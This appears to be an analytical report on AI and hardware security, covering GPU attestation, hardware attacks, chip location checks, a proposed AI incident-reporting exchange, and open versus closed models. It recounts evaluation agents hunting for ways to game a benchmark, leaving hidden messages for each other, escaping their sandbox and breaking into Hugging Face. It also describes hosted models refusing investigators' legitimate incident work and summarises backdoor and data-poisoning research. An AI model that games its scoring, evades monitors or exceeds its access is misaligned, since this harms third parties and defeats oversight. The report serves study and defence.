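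A passing check doesn't show that the approved firmware is free of flaws. A vulnerable version passes for as long as Nvidia's service accepts it. An attacker who stole Nvidia's signing keys, or a government that forced Nvidia to use them, could also produce firmware that passes. Every later check depends on a component or key that security engineers call the root of trust, which the buyer has to accept without proof. Here the root is a key in Nvidia's chip, and Nvidia also supplies the certificates and the expected values the firmware is checked against.

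Trust has to start somewhere, and a buyer who uses Nvidia's chips already trusts Nvidia to design them. It would be a mistake to treat attestation as an independent check. Fortanix, a member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, stores customers' encryption keys and releases them only after attestation succeeds. It advertises "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran", but that proof depends on the chip makers having kept their own keys secret and on their chips having measured the code accurately.

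### What independent researchers have found

Gu and colleagues also tested the H100's protections against someone who controls the host machine, such as a dishonest cloud administrator. They read every address in a 16 MB window through which the host normally manages the GPU, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero, which suggests that the chip's firewall hides nearly everything. However, 1,042 addresses still returned other values. Nvidia hasn't documented what each one does, so nobody outside the company can say whether they matter.

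The team then examined six routes by which data travels between CPU and GPU. On the route for management commands, Nvidia had encrypted the commands but not the information that tracks their order. An attacker could watch this activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. On another route, an attacker could infer something about a transfer's size from how long it took.

The route that matters most to customers carries datasets and model weights through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Much of that code is closed, and Gu and colleagues could offer only what they call "reasoned speculation" about how Nvidia protects it. Overall, they concluded that Nvidia had secured most bulk transfers but left some metadata and timing exposed. They reported their findings to Nvidia's security team and recommended encrypting the metadata too. They tested one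 GPU at a time with drivers that are now old, so newer systems may behave differently.

A GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's. The confidential virtual machine on the CPU holds the data before the GPU gets it and controls the GPU's settings, so an attacker who breaks into it has undermined the protection of both chips. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of confidential virtual machines.

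In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built a device for less than $1,000 and placed it between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to recover the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, and with these keys they could make an unprotected machine look protected. They showed that this also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs. The attack needs physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise to stop such physical attacks, which is a large exclusion for a customer whose main worry is the company that owns the building.

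*GPUHammer* (2025), by Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto, describes an attack that needs no physical access. A program running on the same GPU as the victim could change single bits in the victim's memory by repeatedly accessing its own. One changed bit cut an image model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. The attack worked on the A6000, a workstation card, but the researchers saw no such errors on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which slightly reduces usable memory and speed.

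These findings show which conditions the protection depends on, though none of them lets a stranger on the internet read a customer's model. A buyer who rents whole GPUs, keeps error correction on and uses a data centre with good physical security avoids much of the risk. But the cloud company controls the physical security, and confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust that company.

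### Opening the hardware to inspection

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into their own chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Anyone can read how Caliptra stores keys and measures firmware, so researchers don't have to reconstruct this from patents. However, the published design doesn't show that a factory built the chip to match it. Caliptra also identifies the firmware that runs afterwards but doesn't show that this firmware is sound.

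A company can support Caliptra without using it in every product. Gu and colleagues describe a different arrangement for Nvidia's H100. Its chain of trust starts in Nvidia's own security processor, and some systems put a controller made by Microchip in front of that processor. Buyers of a newer AI chip should ask the manufacturer what that exact model uses.

The Open Compute Project also has a firmware review programme, S.A.F.E., which is unrelated to the alliance's SAFE proposal on incident reports. A manufacturer gives its source code to an approved security firm, which looks for flaws and publishes a short report with the hash of the firmware it reviewed. Customers can use the hash to check whether a device runs that version. The reviewer judges the firmware's quality, which attestation cannot do because it only identifies the firmware.

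However, the manufacturer picks and pays the reviewer, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors before the trial there. Taking part is also voluntary, so the programme covers an AI chip only if its maker submits the firmware. A buyer can look for the device in the published reports and should check that the review covered the firmware version in use.

Other projects replace the closed software above the chip with code that outsiders can read. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for running language models privately on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia H100. Customers can verify each chip's root of trust separately and check a tamper-proof log of the software, but each root of trust still belongs to the company that made the chip.

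The Linux Foundation has taken over TRACE, a specification for hardware-backed evidence about what an AI agent did while running. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* quotes a statement that a neutral home means "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". That can be true of the format in which chips present their evidence, but each manufacturer still decides what its chip measures.

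### Checking where a chip is

Governments also want to use the identity inside a chip to find out whether someone has smuggled it. American export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

One way to check a chip's location is to time its responses. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × t km away. If a server in Singapore gets the response after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km and can't be in southern China, which is roughly 2,000 km away.

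A smuggler can delay the chip's response, but that only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would need a copy of the chip's key on a computer near the server. The location check therefore relies on the same root of trust as attestation.

Signals travel more slowly and less directly through networks than light does in a vacuum, which makes the location estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building.

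The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

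The committee's version of the Chip Security Act is less demanding than the debate about it suggests. Under its central clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the Act becoming law. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted exported chips covered by the Act. The department would choose the mechanism, and either timed signals or periodic visits by inspectors would qualify.

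Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an inspection could move incriminating equipment first. The objection is sound, and the unannounced visits in the Gujarat trial avoided this problem. The Commerce Department could still make its inspections random.

The Act would cost the government little, whichever method it chose. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Congress would need to approve about $12 million in spending through 2031.

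By 9 December 2026, the House had included the Act in its final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, but it was not yet law.

In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supporters say location checks would keep computing power from America's adversaries. The original bill, in ETO's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), adds that if the government can detect smuggling, it can relax other controls and allow larger shipments to partner countries, which should appeal to chip makers.

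The chip industry has publicly objected that the checks may not work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment, so this rests on Foster's word.

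Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November, the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers use this tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. In December 2025, Nvidia had presented its fleet-management software under a headline that called it "opt-in". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

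Nvidia deserves some credit for accepting a rule that burdens its own business, although it did so under heavy political pressure. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. At roughly $50,000 each, they would be worth about $5 billion, less than 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Huang told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone.

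Location checks also worry some foreign buyers. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and about "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". China has an interest in chips that nobody can trace, but a customer in an allied country might also dislike a chip that reports to a foreign government. A published design that outsiders could test would ease some of that concern, because they could confirm, for example, that the chip sends its identity and a signature but nothing about the customer's work.

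### Switching a chip off from a distance

A location check only gets information from a chip. People often discuss it together with remote disabling, which would shut the chip down on command, but none of the three methods that Newsroom America lists from the bill (inspections, company statements and timed signals) would do that.

The security case for remote disabling is that finding a smuggled chip doesn't stop anyone from using it. If the chip is in a country that won't cooperate, the American government may have no other way to act.

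David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, rejected the idea in a 2025 company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in access for the government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Reber did not object to tools such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

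His argument is strong against a universal off switch. Someone who stole the key could stop hospitals and banks at the same time, and repairing the damage might mean replacing chips. The argument is much weaker against location checks, because a stolen location key lets a smuggler lie about where a chip is but doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

Nvidia already has a limited power of this kind. If it revokes a GPU's certificate, attestation fails, and a service like Fortanix's will withhold the customer's keys, which stops the protected work even though the chip still runs. A company that relies on attestation should find out what happens if Nvidia revokes a certificate by mistake or its verification service goes down.

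### What the alliance can verify

The Open Secure AI Alliance's website covers hardware in one line at the bottom of its list of layers: "Hardware identity, isolation, protected keys, and evidence." In early September, the site had no specification for GPU attestation, no firmware review and no test results for any chip.

SPIFFE gives identities to programs, and OpenShell isolates agents through the operating system. Both rely on the hardware without testing it. Press coverage can make the alliance's work on hardware look more advanced than it is. For example, TechRepublic's *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* describes a set of tools that covers "identity" and "isolation", which could be mistaken for hardware checks.

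The alliance could do useful work here without any secrets from Nvidia. The large cloud companies among its members could pool the firmware hashes from their own data centres. If Nvidia's service accepted a special version of the firmware for one customer, that version's hash would stand out because nobody else would have seen it. The alliance could also publish open software for checking attestation reports, fund more research like that of Gu and colleagues, and ask Nvidia to document the 1,042 addresses that remain readable. IBM, whose researchers led that study, is a member, so the alliance has people who know how to do this.

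Other checks need Nvidia's cooperation, because only Nvidia can show reviewers its firmware source code and chip design. An agreement could let reviewers report flaws without publishing the code. If the alliance arranged such a review, the reviewers' independence would depend on who chose them and whether Nvidia could delay their report. The alliance has published no rule that settles either point.

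Even with full cooperation, the alliance couldn't prove that no copy of a chip's key exists, or that every chip matches the design. Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible to audit for physical tampering. An alliance led by a different vendor would have the same limit. For now, an attestation report from an Nvidia GPU has the same value whether or not the customer's cloud provider belongs to the alliance.

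## Judging a promise to share incident reports

When an AI agent does something dangerous, the company that runs it usually investigates in private, and other users of the same model or harness learn nothing. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance want to change this with the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which they proposed on 4 August 2026, a week after the alliance launched. In early September the alliance still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and nothing public suggests that SAFE has started taking reports.

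The existing system for reporting software flaws doesn't suit agents very well. When a model uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability to register, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Krell expects the most valuable reports to be those of near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not. If an agent tries to get past a restriction and fails, nobody outside the company normally hears about it.

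### What members would report

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a SAFE member would have to report when an AI system

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report "certain" near misses, which leaves them some room to decide what counts. A company couldn't avoid reporting an event by calling it an accident, since the draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". The draft also explicitly covers cases where an agent believed it was in a simulation. This is sensible because agents that escaped from tests prompted the proposal.

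Members would also have to preserve evidence. The evidence listed in Virtualization & Cloud Review includes prompts, tool calls, logs, credentials, human approvals, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Investigators need this much detail to tell whether a model ignored a restriction or nobody had set one. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness to a "flight recorder" because it can monitor everything the agent does. But users of Nvidia's NOOA have to check for themselves that recording is turned on.

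Collecting these records in one place is also dangerous. They can contain passwords, customers' data and working methods for breaking into systems, so an exchange that held them for a hundred companies would attract attackers. The safest arrangement would probably be for members to keep the raw records and let investigators examine them when needed.

SAFE would admit AI developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The reporting duties would apply to SAFE's members, so a buyer should ask whether a supplier has joined SAFE, not just the alliance.

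The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises that no single vendor or industry segment will control SAFE's findings. An affected organisation could correct facts but not veto findings. This would stop a company from suppressing an unwelcome conclusion, but the company could still withhold facts. It also matters who chooses the people writing the findings, and the alliance has not published a rule for that. Nvidia and Hugging Face, two of the five companies named as drafters, will belong to the same group once Nvidia's purchase goes through, so any limit on a single vendor's influence would have to apply to them as one vendor.

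### One incident, from discovery to repair

Suppose the invoice company has joined SAFE. On Thursday 1 October, its staff discover that the agent found a supplier's password in an email, logged in to the supplier's accounts system and downloaded some customers' bank details. The agent's sandbox, made by another member, should have blocked the connection. The table combines the deadlines reported by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, on the assumption that they all run from discovery.

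| Deadline | Date | What the company must do | How it could delay or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | From 1 October | Tell the supplier | Wait until it has finished investigating |
| 72 hours | 4 October | Notify exposed customers | Decide that the exposure isn't yet "credible" |
| Four business days | 7 October | Send SAFE a confidential report | Leave out details, or decide that the event isn't reportable |
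| 30 days | 31 October | Publish a preliminary report | Cite a security, legal or investigative reason |
| 90 days | 30 December | Report on repairs | Describe them as still under way |

The duty to publish is the easiest to avoid, because it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints" and a company that expects a lawsuit can always cite a legal constraint. Unless SAFE announced that it was withholding a report and explained why, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had a good reason or was avoiding embarrassment. The duty to tell the supplier is harder to avoid, because the supplier might find the login in its own records.

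For other members, the confidential report matters most. If the sandbox has a general flaw, every company using it is exposed, and SAFE could warn them as early as 7 October. SAFE's reviewers would be expected to check whether a cloud, data or tooling partner had undermined the safeguards, which ought to lead them to the sandbox. But they would rely on the invoice company's evidence, and possibly on cooperation from the sandbox's maker.

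The Linux Foundation says SAFE is meant for learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement". A member that missed every deadline would therefore probably face only the disapproval of other members, so SAFE's promise is not a guarantee.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The proposal is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report problems voluntarily. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots might not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them for violations, so it asked NASA to run it instead.

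In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system. Another radio call had drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction to stay out of controlled airspace. Accascina took the instruction as permission to enter and briefly clipped the corner of the airspace. Nothing bad happened, but another pilot could make the same mistake in heavier traffic.

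A report like this goes through several steps:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, with contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts, who include retired controllers and both active and retired pilots, study the report.
3. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and doesn't keep a copy. It removes identifying details before the report enters the database.
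4. Anyone can search the database or read the lessons in NASA's bulletin, *CALLBACK*.

Pilots who file reports get two kinds of legal protection. A federal regulation, listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, stops the FAA from using a report against the pilot who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still find the pilot at fault but will normally waive the penalty. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the finding stays. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must file within ten days, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

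NASA's *CALLBACK* puts the total at over 2.3 million reports, and more than 10,000 now generally arrive each month. That is strong evidence that people in aviation trust the system. It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since 1976. Nor can anyone tell from the reports how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it.

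SAFE would share some of these features. It would accept reports of near misses, keep reports confidential and turn them into guidance. The Linux Foundation, like NASA, has no power to fine anyone. But TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026) notes that reports would go to the alliance, not to an independent third party. The draft includes removing identities as a design principle, but there is no working procedure for it yet, and there is no waiver.

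Removing names would also protect SAFE's members less than it protects pilots, because many pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports. An incident involving a particular model, sandbox and cloud service might fit only two or three members, and their competitors could probably guess which one.

Pilots can also report without their employer's approval, whereas SAFE's deadlines apply to organisations. An engineer whose managers preferred not to disclose an incident might therefore have no way to report it. Independent researchers could take part, but they would rarely know about a near miss inside someone else's company.

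Aviation is also a poor comparison for the most serious incidents. ASRS doesn't protect reports about accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards any it receives to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. Flight recorders are used mostly to investigate accidents. In the United States, that is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board, a public agency that can compel people to provide evidence. An agent breaking into another company's system is closer to an accident than to a pilot briefly entering airspace without clearance. Giving the agent's operator immunity would be hard to justify, though the argument for protecting reports of near misses is much stronger.

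### What a member risks by reporting

An incident report mostly benefits companies other than the one that files it. In a hypothetical exchange with 121 members, each member has one incident a year. Reporting it costs the member $200,000 in legal risk and lost sales, and saves each of the other 120 members $10,000. If everyone reports, each member gains $1.2 million from the others' reports and pays $200,000 for its own, a net gain of $1 million. But a member that keeps quiet while the others report saves the $200,000 and still gets the $1.2 million. If every member reasons this way, the exchange receives no reports.

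SAFE could refuse to share findings with members that don't contribute. That would work if it knew which members had incidents to report, but a company that files no reports may have avoided incidents through care or luck, or may have had incidents and not reported them.

Lawsuits are probably the largest cost. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the preserved records. Companies often have to preserve evidence anyway once they expect a lawsuit, but SAFE adds an early account of the failure in the company's own words. Because that account is written before anyone fully understands what happened, a cautious lawyer would want it to be as short as possible.

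Insurers may also be interested in incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance among their uses. Using reports this way could reward careful companies in the long run, but a member that reports more than its competitors might look riskier to an insurer than it is. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) observes the same problem with public opinion, since companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

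Reports can also help competitors. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, and early knowledge of how agents fail would help them improve these products or find customers. That may be good for security, but the company that had the incident might resent competitors benefiting from its report. An exchange can reduce the problem by letting only a small staff read the full reports and sending members just what they need to protect themselves.

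Reports that blame Nvidia would be a harder test of the promise. A member that traces an incident to one of Nvidia's drivers may depend on Nvidia for its next delivery of chips, or have Nvidia as a shareholder. It might prefer to tell Nvidia privately, even if Nvidia never threatened it.

Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, is more optimistic. He told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams already exchange information about attackers every day, often informally, but it usually concerns what a criminal did to their company. SAFE calls for reports of what a company's own agent did to someone else. Support for a draft is also weak evidence that a company's lawyers will approve a report after a real incident.

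Justin Philip Flores raises another difficulty in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, so a pilot has good reason to file and claim the waiver. But nobody outside an AI company can see most of what its agents do. Even in the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders. SAFE may therefore receive many reports of incidents others have already noticed and few of the near misses Krell considers most valuable.

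### What American law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main American law on this kind of sharing. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as a method of attack or a security vulnerability, and protects them from lawsuits over the exchange itself. Companies must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act also exempts these exchanges from antitrust law, which otherwise limits what competitors may discuss.

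This protection would cover only part of a SAFE report. The stolen password and the flaw in the sandbox would probably qualify as threat indicators. A log showing that the agent misunderstood its instructions might not qualify. The invoice company could also still be sued over the break-in, because the Act's liability protection covers only the sharing of information. The Act preserves legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court, for information that companies give to the federal government, but it has no such provision for information they give to an alliance.

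The Act also has an expiry date. Congress let it lapse on 1 October 2025, revived it that November until the end of January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. It will protect a report filed after that date only if Congress renews it again, so a member should have a lawyer check before relying on it.

Antitrust is probably the smaller obstacle. In a 2014 joint policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The statement is guidance and doesn't grant immunity, but it doesn't depend on the Act.

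Legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will contribute. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system for sharing threat indicators under the 2015 Act. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, after a major federal contributor stopped sending data. These indicators are technical data, not incident reports, so the drop is weak evidence of how many reports SAFE would get, but it shows how much a sharing system can depend on one participant.

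OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known recent incidents, belong instead to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. SAFE would include many more companies that use AI. An arrangement between the two groups could give SAFE's members warnings from the developers of closed models, who are likely to notice some failures first.

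The alliance could fix several of SAFE's weaknesses without a new law. It could have a university or another outside body hold the reports, and let individual engineers file them. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default, with narrow, documented exceptions that expire. SAFE could also publish, every quarter, how many reports it received, how many members sent them, how many concerned near misses and how many it is withholding. Only lawmakers or regulators could waive penalties, and Flores doubts that they would do so for AI companies after this summer's incidents.

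## Testing the claim that open models help defenders

Nvidia's description of open models as "defensive assets" combines the claims that defenders can run open-weight models on their own machines, adapt them to their own work, and inspect them for flaws. The best evidence that running them locally helps defenders comes from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

### How the agents got in

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software (OpenAI, 2026). Each agent had to exploit a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and made the models less likely to refuse. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program that fetches packages for them.

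Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were mostly those stuck on these tasks. The three investigators, from the evaluator METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. On 8 July, one agent started using folder names in Artifactory to leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

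Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the answers.

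The technical report from OpenAI gives the main steps:

- **9 July:** An agent exploits an unknown flaw in Artifactory and reaches the internet.
- **10 July:** An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the message board.
- **11 July:** An agent uploads a dataset that tricks Hugging Face's servers into returning their own files, including internal credentials. Agents then use a second flaw in the same system to run commands, and take full control of a server.
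- **12 July:** Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers.
- **13 July:** Agents get into private source code and propose a change to it, which never reaches the live product.

The agents ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the benchmarks.

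OpenAI had missed some warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with first detecting the intrusion. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They started with closed models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the real attack commands that staff needed to submit. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

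The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The model helped the team reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It also decoded most of the agents' hidden data. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding revealed. Hugging Face estimates that the whole analysis took hours instead of days.

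Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attack data inside Hugging Face. Sending them to OpenAI's hosted models would have given them to the company whose agents were responsible for the attack, though neither company knew that at the time.

This is good evidence that an open-weight model can be useful when a closed one refuses. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better at the work, since the closed models never did the part they refused. Hugging Face also has far more AI expertise and computing power than most companies, and a commercial interest in open models. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a victim with little hardware could do the same. Another replied that four small desktop machines would be enough, but neither reader had test results.

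The case also doesn't show that more open models would lead to fewer break-ins. The attackers were closed models, so keeping their weights private didn't protect Hugging Face. But the refusals that hampered the investigation were a product decision, which a provider could change without releasing weights. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

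It advised having a capable model ready before an incident. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack for security chiefs, gives the same advice in a note for SANS, a security training institute. A company can do this without joining an alliance. It should test the exact copy it plans to use, because noze reports that Hugging Face ran a version quantized by Nvidia, and Z.ai's signature wouldn't cover that version.

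### Giving vetted defenders access to closed models

The programmer Willison (2026) thinks the incident is the strongest case yet that uneven access to models makes software harder to secure. A developer can reduce that imbalance by releasing a model's weights, or by keeping the model closed and giving selected defenders a version that refuses fewer requests.

OpenAI has a scheme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion. It announced this on 21 July, eight days after the agents' last recorded action. Access that late can help a company rebuild its defences, but it can't help in the first days of an investigation. A company that wants to rely on vetted access should therefore apply in advance and check that the model will accept real attack data.

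Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, is a larger example. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Several of the open-model alliance's leading supporters were therefore also using a restricted closed model for defence.

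At the launch, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That is a strong result from a model whose weights no outsider could download. But more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched then. Finding flaws faster doesn't protect anyone until maintainers can fix them, which is the problem Akrites was set up to solve.

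Glasswing also leaves out most defenders. A small hospital or a volunteer project may never be among the few dozen organisations with access, although it benefits when one of them fixes software it uses. The developer decides who qualifies and can withdraw access. Glasswing was also designed for finding flaws in software, so its results don't show whether vetted access would work well during a break-in.

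Vetted access could probably have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals, but not its concern about sending credentials to another company. A defender can use the strongest closed model available for routine searches and keep an open-weight model for sensitive data or requests the provider refuses.

### Adapting a model

There is less evidence for the claim about adaptation. Hugging Face doesn't report having trained GLM-5.2 further, so the July incident doesn't test it.

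A better example comes from Cisco, a member of the alliance. In 2025 it further trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on security texts. In Cisco's own tests, the result matched the 70-billion-parameter version on some security tasks. This is a benefit because a smaller model is cheaper to run on a company's own machines. But benchmark scores don't show that security teams stop more attacks with an adapted model than with a general one.

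Customers can also adapt some closed models through a service that the developer controls. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo further. Open weights give users more freedom, including to remove the model's safeguards.

Further training can also introduce a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained an open-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in poisoned examples where it complied if a trigger phrase was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. A company that adapts a model on examples from outside contractors therefore can't count on its own clean data to offset a few poisoned examples.

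### Reading weights and reading code

Defenders can inspect an open-weight model, but not the way they review source code. If the invoice company's backdoor were in an ordinary program, a line of source code would check for reference numbers ending in "QZ7". A reviewer could find that line, see what it did and delete it. If the line were new, comparing the code with the previous version would show it.

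A model can learn the same rule without containing any such line. It turns the text of the invoice into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers of weights. The rule may be spread across many unlabeled weights that also take part in harmless work. Comparing two versions of the model doesn't help much either, because further training usually changes a large share of the weights slightly.

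Open weights let a tester do more than a hosted service does. The tester can run the model millions of times without asking permission, record what happens inside it and compare it with related models. These tests are experiments on the model rather than a review of readable code, and they can miss problems.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors will escape any practical test. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loan applications.

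A dishonest company can replace the training procedure that would produce an honest classifier h with one that produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any application x to produce x′, for which the classifier reverses its decision, so h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). It could then sell rejected applicants a small change to their form that guarantees approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from h.

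One way to build such a backdoor is with digital signatures. The altered application carries a signature in details that nobody would notice, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and the model reverses its decision only if the signature is valid. Finding an application that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. This method works for any classifier, but the backdoor stays hidden only from testers who can do no more than submit applications and see the decisions. A tester who could examine the model's workings might notice the part that checks signatures.

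The second construction resists detection even by testers with full access, including to the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. The proof covers much simpler models than those behind today's agents.

| What the tester has | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
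|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier | Nobody can forge the digital signatures |
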